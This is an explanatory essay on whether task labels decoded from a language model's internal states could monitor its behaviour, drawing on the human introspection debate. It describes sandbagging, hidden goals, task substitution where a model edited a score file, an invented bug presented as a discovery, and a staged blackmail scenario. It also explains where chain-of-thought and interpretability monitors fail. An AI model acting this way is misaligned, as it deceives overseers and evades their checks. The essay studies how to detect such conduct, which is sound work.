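# Using a language model's internal task label to monitor what it is doing

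## What a task label inside a language model is, and how it is read

A task label is a word or phrase, decoded from a language model's internal state, that names what the model is doing. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and its written output shows only the result. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have several methods for turning those numbers into words. Some of these words, such as "counting" or "fake", name the task under way. A supervisor who could trust such labels could compare them with the assigned task and notice a mismatch, but it is not obvious that anyone should trust them. Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar problem, which is how accurately people describe their own thinking.

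One example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They gave the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." As the model counted to five, the states in its middle layers decoded to "counting", with "halfway" and "done" marking its progress. "Thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness" also ranked high, which fits the second half of the prompt. In the last few layers, the next word of the output replaced these words.

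In this example, "counting" may be little more than a repetition of the word "count" in the prompt. "Halfway" and "done" are more interesting because they occur in neither the prompt nor the output. The researchers also chose which words to track in their display, so the example shows that a label can be present but is little evidence of how often someone who didn't know what to look for would find one. Some decoded words are also not labels. When Sonnet 4.5 silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" through "nine" to "seven". The first two words name the task, while "nine" is an intermediate result and "seven" is the answer.

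### From internal state to word list

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. At the top, a fixed matrix called the unembedding, W_U, converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier next tokens. In the middle, the vector no longer represents just the current token but doesn't yet represent a prediction, so applying W_U there may not give meaningful scores.

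Gurnee and colleagues approach the middle through cause and effect. Suppose someone nudges the vector h at some layer and position t by a tiny amount. The nudge travels up through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position t, and also at later positions, since the model can look back at earlier ones. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. The researchers compute this matrix many times and take the average:

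J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Their standard version uses a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from something like the model's original training text. Out of this comes one fixed square matrix per layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then consists of a single line:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

J first maps the middle-layer state to roughly what the later layers would turn it into on average. The norm step then rescales the result, as the model does before producing output. W_U gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Sorting the tokens by these numbers gives a ranked list of words that this state tends to make the model say, now or later.

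Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts helps separate a state's general tendency to make a word available from its effects in a particular prompt. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to arrive at "spider" at some intermediate point, and in this prompt that state pushes the output towards "8". A Jacobian from this prompt alone would mix that push with the state's general tendency to make the word "spider" available. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts mostly removes the push towards "8" and keeps the general tendency. The Jacobian is also averaged over later positions because a model may hold a word like "halfway" without being about to write it, and a lens built only on the next token could miss that. In practice, this choice seems to matter less than this reasoning suggests. Gurnee and colleagues tried counting only the effect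 on the present token, along with several other variants, and got qualitatively similar results. They also found that ten prompts were enough to beat the older methods.

J is a linear approximation of a nonlinear process. Because it is also an average, it describes typical effects, and we can't use it to determine what the remaining layers will do with a particular state and prompt.

A toy example shows what J contributes. In this example, the internal state is h = (1, 2), J swaps the two coordinates, and there is no normalisation. The vocabulary has three words, with output vectors "count" (1, 0), "translate" (0, 1) and "cat" (−1, 0). Applying J to h gives (2, 1). Each word's score is the dot product of its output vector with (2, 1).

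| Word | Score with J | Share with J | Score without J | Share without J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count | 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.26 |
| translate | 1 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.71 |
| cat | −2 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.04 |

The J-lens ranks "count" first. The right-hand columns show an older method, the logit lens, which applies W_U directly to the middle-layer state and ranks "translate" first. The logit lens is the J-lens with J set to the identity matrix, so using it means assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. That assumption is false in the toy model, where the middle layer stores "count" in the second coordinate, so the logit lens gives a confident but wrong label.

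In real models, the assumption is nearly right in the upper layers and gets worse in the lower ones. On one prompt where the answer "red" depends on first working out "Mars", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below them. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, repeats the comparison on a 34-layer version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" entered the J-lens list at layer 21 and topped it from layer 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" became visible only after layer 26. This result covers a single prompt, but it comes from outside Anthropic and from a much smaller model.

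Like the J-lens, the tuned lens fits a linear map for each layer, but it trains that map to match the model's final prediction. This is the wrong target for studying the model's intermediate steps. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens read "red" from 38% of the way up the layers, which hid the step that led to that answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three methods on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens recovered the most concepts on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The researchers regard this as a point in its favour, which is reasonable because a supervisor can see the next token once the model produces it.

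### How much of the state the labels cover

Each vocabulary token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, the direction in the residual stream that counts towards that token's score. The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, so a mixture of enough of these vectors could rebuild almost any state, and would not pick out a distinct part of the state that words can express. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that one can build by adding up a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts only. A state's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the part of the state outside the J-space.

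In the toy case, if only one word is allowed, the nearest point to (1, 2) is (0, 2), which is pure "count", and the remainder is (1, 0). The J-space component there holds four fifths of the squared length. In Claude, by contrast, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's states, so this kind of reading misses at least 90% of that variance. Even so, swapping one word direction for another in the J-space can change the model's answer.

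The researchers got the figure of 25 by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at about 25. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at "a few dozen concepts". This overstates it, because many vectors can serve one idea. After reading just the word "shark", the model had "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" in its readout. When the researchers fed in lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any moment. Sonnet 4.5 could hold two concepts at once when instructed to, but it had difficulty working through multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. A task label has to share this space with the contents of the task, and it may be most likely to drop out when the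 task is hard, which is when a supervisor would most like to see it.

Readouts also vary with depth in the network. In the first third, they are mostly noise. From about 38% of the way up they become coherent, and the same word tends to persist across neighbouring positions, as one would expect of a label for an ongoing activity. From about 92% they show just the upcoming token, so the place to look for task labels is between those two depths. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the early layers hold nothing that words could express or whether the J-lens fails to decode it.

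### Labels longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only show concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) shows up as "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the person reading has to put them together. "Blackmail" shows up as "black". This makes monitoring harder, because many of the labels a supervisor would want, such as "answering wrongly on purpose", are phrases.

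The ranked list also has no grammar, so it doesn't show what each word describes. In one staged test, where Sonnet 4.5 discovered an executive's affair and could have used it for blackmail, "fake" appeared in the readout early on, apparently because the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. In a coding session, "fake" described the model's own misconduct, appearing as Claude Opus 4.6 was about to insert an invented bug and present it as a discovery.

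Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the first problem, which they call the template lens. They took about 12,700 common words. For each word w they had Claude write short passages that lead up to w without ever using it, ran the model on those passages, and averaged its internal state at the final position to get μ_w. The template for w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average state over all the passages, Σ is the covariance of the states, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common, and the inverse covariance discounts directions in which the states vary a lot anyway. What remains is the direction that best separates moments when the model is about to say w from moments when it isn't. On the blackmail test the template lens returned "blackmail" whole. On 126 prompts whose unspoken intermediate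 ran from one to four tokens, the J-lens got sharply worse as the word got longer, while the template lens stayed about level.

It also has faults. Someone must choose the vocabulary beforehand, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Because the method relies on correlation, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Some words also kept turning up where they weren't relevant, and the researchers filtered them out. A deeper worry about both lenses is that a template for "sabotage" comes from passages where the model is about to write the word "sabotage", but a model that is sabotaging something might have no tendency to use the word.

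Natural language autoencoders describe a model's internal states in free text rather than word lists. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an internal state in place of a token and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original state. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each state. After this warm-up, the rebuilt states capture 30 to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer more when the rebuilt state is closer to the original, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of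 the descriptions, which raises the figure to 60 to 80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helps keep the descriptions readable. The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some make plainly false claims about the prompt.

### What a monitor would have to catch

Developers already have an easy way to monitor many models, which is to have a second model read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety but warns that some misbehaviour would still go undetected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In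 the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

One of these properties is the model's need to write out its reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to ordinary progress in language models, so it does not seem particular to GPT-6 Astra. Base models that predict text better also reason better without written steps. The researchers expect models to become harder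 to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

Reading a model's internal states is attractive because reasoning the model doesn't write down still has to happen there. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 directly, but reading its internal states with the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths. A monitor that could read intentions in the same way would be valuable, and three kinds of behaviour are obvious targets.

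*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability, usually on a test. For example, a model would be sandbagging if it could write working attack code but submitted broken code on a test of dangerous skills so that its developer would release it with fewer restrictions. Sandbagging is already a research area, and in December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting it.

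A *hidden goal* is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have one. They trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The model learned to cater to those biases and to conceal this from users. For example, it may add chocolate to a banana bread recipe without telling the user why.

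*Task substitution* is doing a different task from the one assigned and presenting the result as that of the assigned task. In an audit before Opus 4.6's release, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the file that held the score and left the system unchanged.

In theory, task labels seem best suited to the last of these. The model is instructed to "improve the system", so a label like "falsifying" would directly contradict its instructions. A sandbagging model is doing the assigned test, only badly, so the label "answering questions" would be accurate but useless. The monitor would need a label for how the model is doing the task. To detect a hidden goal, it would need a label for the model's purpose, which may be present all the time or only on the occasional prompt where it makes a difference.

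A monitor needs to catch problems without raising too many false alarms, because human reviewers are scarce. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended, and it describes monitors as triggers for automated safeguards or human review. If 100 of a million transcripts contain a real problem, a monitor that catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers then open roughly 112 transcripts for every real case. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, nearly half of the alarms are real.

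The J-lens takes little compute, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and no extra training, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest running it at scale to flag transcripts for review. False alarms are more of a problem, because suspicious words also have innocent uses. When a user asks Sonnet 4.5 to play a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" frequently rank high at the start of its turns, though neither does when it answers as itself. A monitor triggered by any word related to pretence would flag a lot of harmless role-play, so anyone setting an alarm on a word first needs to know how often that word appears in ordinary use.

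## The sceptical view: people report plausible theories, not their own processes

A label such as "counting" might appear because the model is counting, or only because the prompt makes counting the obvious task. Psychologists face the same problem with people's reports about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually explain their judgements and choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a response, not by observing their own thinking, even though it feels to them like looking inward.

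The argument separates the results of thinking from the process that produces them. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once but have no idea how they retrieved it. By the 1970s several cognitive psychologists had extended this point from memory and perception to judgement and problem solving. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that these psychologists had done so without evidence, and had not explained where people's accounts of their own judgements come from if people cannot see the process. People have nothing to say about how they retrieve a name, but they talk readily about why they took a job or dislike a colleague.

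Nisbett had already raised the question in a 1966 experiment with Schachter, in which participants took electric shocks of rising intensity. The experimenters first gave some of them a dummy pill and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling, which shocks can also cause. This group tolerated four times as much current as participants who could attribute their symptoms only to the shocks. The experimenters thought the group had attributed the symptoms to the pill, but only 3 of the 12 remembered thinking so. A typical participant guessed that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

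### Influences that people missed

The psychologist Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When participants had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, instead described images of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also showed some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. So even the people who correctly named the hint may have picked the most plausible cause they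 could remember.

In one of a series of small studies by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. These answers bore little relation to the actual influence. For some target words nobody reported an effect, and for others the number of people who reported one was up to 2.4 times the number the pair could have influenced.

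In the best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, call this study's task strange and contrived, because real shoppers choose between products that differ. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. For example, a shopper might compare the weave of each pair, find that the last one feels best, and report all of this correctly without knowing that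 its position made it feel best. This seems to me a fair point about what the shoppers could know, but their reports still don't explain their choices, since position would predict the next shopper's choice better than weave would.

In another study, participants watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. Most people who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. These features were essentially the same in both versions, so his warmth or coldness must have driven the ratings. Participants reported their attitudes correctly but denied this influence. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that their dislike of his accent, looks and mannerisms had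 lowered their opinion of him.

People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib changed the passage's rated emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact.

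Nisbett and Wilson admit they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so these results don't measure how often people are wrong in daily life. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. But the researchers' own predictions about which influences would work were no more accurate than the participants' reports, which fits their view that everyone was judging by what seemed plausible.

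### What outsiders guessed

Wrong reports alone don't show that people rely on theories, since inaccurate introspection could also produce them. To separate these possibilities, Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with outsiders who had not gone through the mental process being reported. If the outsiders gave the same answers, there would be no need to assume that participants had a private source of information.

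Nisbett and Bellows ran the most detailed comparison. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and then judged how much each factor had affected each rating. The outsiders, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for that person. The researchers calculated each factor's actual effect by comparing average ratings with and without it.

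| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' predictions | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson explain this by arguing that everyone in a culture learns what is supposed to indicate intelligence. For the other three qualities, the shared theories were wrong, and participants and outsiders made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, on which a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider given a general description of the situation. The same standard could apply to a model, with a reader of the prompt as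 the outsider.

These figures are uncertain because each correlation comes from only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. A correlation of 0.14 from five points is compatible with a true value that is strongly negative or strongly positive. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also object to treating agreement with outsiders as evidence that participants lack access to their own processes. Two people can reach the same answer by different routes, and if both are right, they have to agree. The intelligence ratings therefore can't show whether participants had access. Shared mistakes are better evidence, because we wouldn't expect people who could see their own process to make the same errors as people who couldn't.

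Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, criticised Nisbett and Bellows's statistical test for averaging over participants, which hides whether each person knew what had affected their own judgement. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, by equal amounts. Even if every reader reported this correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the averages would not show that the readers knew. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data person by person and found that participants who called a factor influential tended to have given above-average ratings on that item. *In Search of Introspection*, MacCoun's (1983) thesis reviewing the dispute, describes these correlations as small but significant. They are evidence of some individual knowledge, although a participant who had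 just given a high rating might also have inferred that the applicant's good points had raised it.

Several critics also thought it unfair to ask people about the effect of a factor when they had seen only one version of it. Even the researchers could find the effect only by comparing versions. Nisbett and Ross replied in 1980 that we see only one version in daily life too, since we meet a warm teacher or a cold one and never the same teacher as both. They added that someone who sees many versions could learn about their judgements by watching their own behaviour, as an outsider would.

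The psychologist Peter White ran the kind of experiment the critics wanted. As MacCoun describes it, White's participants in 1980 read a few facts about each of 32 fictitious people, rated how much they liked each person, and reported how much each fact had affected the rating. This let White score each participant's accuracy. One group reported straight after each rating and another waited a week. The immediate reports were significantly more accurate on three of five traits, but this advantage disappeared when White averaged over participants, as Nisbett and his colleagues had. A general theory about what makes people likeable shouldn't fade in a week, so the immediate group seems to have used some other information as well. Nisbett and Ross would point out that this could have been a fresh memory of their ratings.

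Later studies gave conflicting results. Wright and Rip asked high school students and their parents to rank 32 hypothetical colleges, and found that people described their own priorities better than their relatives did. In a study by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their mood and its possible causes every day for two months. Their beliefs at the end about what affected their mood were far from the statistical estimates and almost identical to outsiders' guesses. The delay might explain some of the inaccuracy, since White's more accurate group reported immediately. But in MacCoun's own experiment, accuracy was significant overall, and neither thinking aloud nor waiting a week to report made a significant difference. The claim that people have no access at all to their own processes looks too strong on this evidence, but nobody had shown that their access was good enough to rely on.

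### What would count as access

Smith and Miller objected more generally that no result could refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory. Nisbett and Wilson could take a wrong report as evidence that people lack access to their own processes, and explain a correct one by saying that the person happened to hold a correct theory. The comparison with outsiders partly answers this objection, because reports that were reliably more accurate than the outsiders' accounts would count against Nisbett and Wilson.

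The term "process" is harder to define. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a lot about the contents of their minds, such as their feelings and what they are attending to. They class the professor's image of monkeys as an intermediate result, which may have helped him reach the solution but wasn't the process that found it. Smith and Miller suspected that "content" would come to mean whatever people report correctly. White pointed out that any process breaks down into smaller ones, so there is always a further level that the person hasn't described. In 1987 he concluded that the original proposal was "at present untestable". Johansson and colleagues quote that passage to explain why this line of research stalled.

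Task labels raise the same difficulty. When a model's states decode to "21", "42" and "49" during a calculation, a sceptic could say that these are intermediate results and that the multiplication itself remains hidden. But a supervisor doesn't need to see every step. Nisbett and Ross asked a more useful version of the question, whether a person knows that a particular response depends on a particular influence. For a monitor, the equivalent is whether the label changes when the model switches from the assigned task to another.

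Many of the human reports also answered "why" questions after the event. Answering such a question means identifying a cause, which usually takes a comparison with other cases. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, argues that Nisbett and Wilson generalised too far from these questions, and that people may be much better at describing what they are experiencing at a given moment. Nisbett and Wilson themselves wrote that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate, and that a proper test would involve interrupting a process as it happened. Ericsson and Simon built their defence of verbal reports around a similar distinction between describing current experience and explaining its causes. The distinction matters here because the label "counting" describes a current activity and doesn't explain it.

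### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson could compare reports with average effects, but they usually couldn't prove that any one person's report was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the face the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

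Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13%. The researchers put detection at no more than 26%, even counting the switches participants identified in later interviews. Some participants justified their choice with features found only in the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. These can't have been their original reasons. Independent raters, who didn't know which reports followed a switch, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between reports on real and switched choices.

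In the 2006 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues compared 228 reports on real choices with 163 on undetected switches, using more than 30 measures of language. No difference remained significant after a standard correction for running so many tests, although similar methods revealed more than 20 differences between men's and women's reports. This suggests that people may produce genuine and invented reasons in much the same way. But the researchers acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one.

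Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that the interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch and were too polite to mention it. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a switch, and many were surprised to learn what had happened. The objection that the task encouraged inattention is harder to dismiss. Johansson and colleagues expected that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if told to look for them. The choices also had no consequences, and participants explained them with the wrong face in front of them, which encouraged them to describe that face.

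Some participants, however, described the face they had originally chosen, for example praising a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so their reports at least partly reflected the real choice. In a commentary on the 2006 paper, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard accepted that people had invented reasons but questioned whether all introspection is so detached from reality. The experiment shows that a confident, detailed explanation can be false, but not how often explanations are false when nobody has switched the cards.

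### What the view predicts for a task label

Researchers decode a model's internal state without asking it anything, so these findings don't transfer directly, but a similar mechanism could operate. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people learn from their culture which causes go with which responses. Language models similarly learn from human text which activities go with which requests. A model asked for a translation may therefore be disposed to output "translating" even if it isn't producing the answer by translating, and the J-lens would then show that word.

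If the sceptics are right, the label will name the task that the prompt makes plausible. It will usually be correct, because models usually do roughly what the prompt asks, but it will be wrong when the model is actually doing something else. For example, if a model were supposed to improve a system but edited the score file instead, its label would still be "optimising", and a monitor relying on that label would not detect the problem.

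Nisbett and Wilson's account also suggests which departures would be hardest to see. They expected people to overlook influences that seem too trivial to matter, such as the order of the options, and to overlook things that did not happen. A model that favours the last answer on a list might therefore still carry a label for weighing the answers, and one that sandbags by leaving out a step might have no label for the omission. But they allowed that people can know whether they are pursuing a particular intention. If a model's plans resemble human intentions in this respect, a deliberate plan to fail a test might be easier to find than a bias absorbed in training, such as the preference for chocolate in recipes.

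This makes labels difficult to validate. A researcher who checked them on ordinary tasks could find near-perfect accuracy, as Nisbett and Bellows did for judgements of intelligence, and learn nothing about whether labels are accurate when the prompt suggests one process and the model uses another. The useful tests are cases of this kind where the model's process is known. Researchers also can't assume that a wrong label will be weaker or vaguer than a right one, since people who gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected sounded as certain as everyone else.

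## The conditional view: reports made during a task are sound for attended thoughts

Three years after Nisbett and Wilson's article, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, as long as they do so at the time and nobody asks them to explain it. Their argument, which they expanded into a book in 1984 (revised in 1993), is still the main theory behind studies in which people think aloud.

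Psychologists already trust some reports, as Ericsson and Simon pointed out. When a participant announces the solution to a problem, no experimenter doubts that she has found it, because she could hardly have announced it otherwise. Ericsson and Simon wanted to apply the same reasoning to what people say while they are still working on a problem. They argued that psychologists who record speech need a theory of how the speaker produces it, just as physicists who weigh things need a theory of the pan balance. If an experimenter asks whether someone used subgoals, "yes" is weak evidence, since people can say it without remembering anything. If the person names a particular subgoal without prompting, and it fits the moves they made, it is much harder to explain how they could have named it without having used it.

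### What people can put into words

In Ericsson and Simon's model, short-term memory holds the few things a person has just attended to, perhaps four at a time. Long-term memory holds far more, but people have to retrieve its contents before they can report them, and they may retrieve the wrong thing. Someone who thinks aloud puts part of their short-term memory into words. They can't report anything that never enters it. For example, people recognise a face in a fraction of a second, and only the result reaches short-term memory.

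Ericsson and Simon divide reports into three levels, according to how much extra work the speaker has to do.

- **Level 1** is saying something that is already in verbal form, such as the numbers in a mental sum. This should neither change the person's thinking nor slow it down.
- **Level 2** is putting a non-verbal thought, such as an image, into words. This takes time, but the thoughts should still come in the same order.
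- **Level 3** is reporting something that takes further thought, such as the reasons for a move, or only those thoughts that fit a certain description. People often don't have their reasons in mind while they act, so they have to come up with some, and these new thoughts can change what they do next.

Only Level 3 should therefore change how people think, and the early evidence mostly fitted this. Karpf had 40 people think aloud while they worked out which features distinguished pairs of letters, and had 20 others do the task in silence. The two groups solved about as many problems, but thinking aloud took roughly 50% longer, as expected at Level 2. Gagné and Smith asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. They needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and did better on a harder version afterwards.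 Wilder and Harvey later found the same reduction in moves when people stated their reasons silently, which suggests that the benefit came from having to find reasons and that speaking contributed little.

### Multiplying 36 by 24 aloud

In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) recommend this calculation as a warm-up for thinking aloud. They give "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty" as examples of what people say. These fragments make sense once we work through the calculation.

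| Step | What the person might say | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | "carry the 2" | how 24 came to mind |
| 4 × 3 = 12, plus the carried 2 | "fourteen" | how 12 came to mind |
| 4 × 36 = 144 | "one forty four" | how the digits fit together |
| 20 × 36 = 720 | "seven twenty" | doubling 36 and adding a zero |
| 144 + 720 = 864 | "eight sixty-four" | adding each column |

Most adults can't say how they got from "4 times 6" to 24. They recall the answer in one step, so there is nothing in between to report. A child who worked it out by adding sixes would pass through 12 and 18, and could report both.

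Ericsson and Simon compare this effect of practice to compiling a computer program. The compiled version typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected. Dean and Martin found a similar effect when people learned pairs of syllables. Most participants reported using a linking item from an earlier list to remember at least one pair. A group that kept practising for ten more trials after learning the list reported fewer of these links.

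Experts can still report some of their reasoning. Chess masters who think aloud describe plans and weigh up moves, and Ericsson and Simon argue that this reasoning is part of what makes them better than other players. Practice removes particular steps from what people can report, but it may leave the difficult decisions reportable. However, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot noticed that grandmasters, like other people thinking aloud, tended not to mention information that led them straight to the right move.

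The person in the example gives an incomplete but true report. Suppose someone asks her later how she got 864, and she says she multiplied 36 by 25 and subtracted 36. This method sounds sensible and gives the right answer, but she didn't use it. Ericsson and Simon think false reports like this mostly arise when people try to fill a gap. In one experiment, a boy playing on a wheel of fortune had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he gave an incomplete answer, saying he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a wrong description that would have misled them.

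The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A thought's absence from the record is therefore poor evidence that the person didn't have it. People also tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding, so a gap can mean that a step was too easy to notice or that the person was too busy to speak.

### Explaining Nisbett and Wilson's results

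The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Ericsson and Simon point out that their model places in short-term memory almost exactly the mental contents that Nisbett and Wilson think people can report. They argue that Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave poor answers because the experimenters asked for something other than these contents.

Some questions asked for information the participants had never had. A person who took more electric shock than average can't remember why, because the answer depends on a comparison with people he never met. Readers of the Updike passage had no memory of reading it without the crib. Other questions gave enough background for people to answer by guessing, which is easier than searching one's memory. Many also came too long after the event for the relevant thoughts to be in short-term memory.

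Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret Maier's experiment with the two cords. Participants who said the solution came to them all at once didn't mention the swinging cord, but everyone who described more than one step did. Ericsson and Simon suggest that for the first group, the hint was in short-term memory only briefly because it led so directly to the solution. This fits their theory, but nobody measured what those participants were attending to. Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that without new experiments, they can only speculate about what people had in mind in any of these studies.

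This leaves their theory open to the objection that Smith and Miller made to Nisbett and Wilson's. Ericsson and Simon can explain any correct report by saying that the person attended to the thought, and any wrong or missing report by saying that the person didn't. The theory is useful only if it can predict which reports will be accurate.

Reports made during a task offer a better test. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, participants put about 72% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time, so they seemed to know more than they could say. Dulany and O'Connell realised that guessing could explain most of the gap. With two piles, a person who knows the answer 44% of the time and guesses otherwise will be right 72% of the time. When Dulany and O'Connell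 repeated the experiment, participants sorted the card according to their stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The agreement is impressive, although people may feel obliged to follow a rule they have just announced.

### Testing whether thinking aloud changes performance

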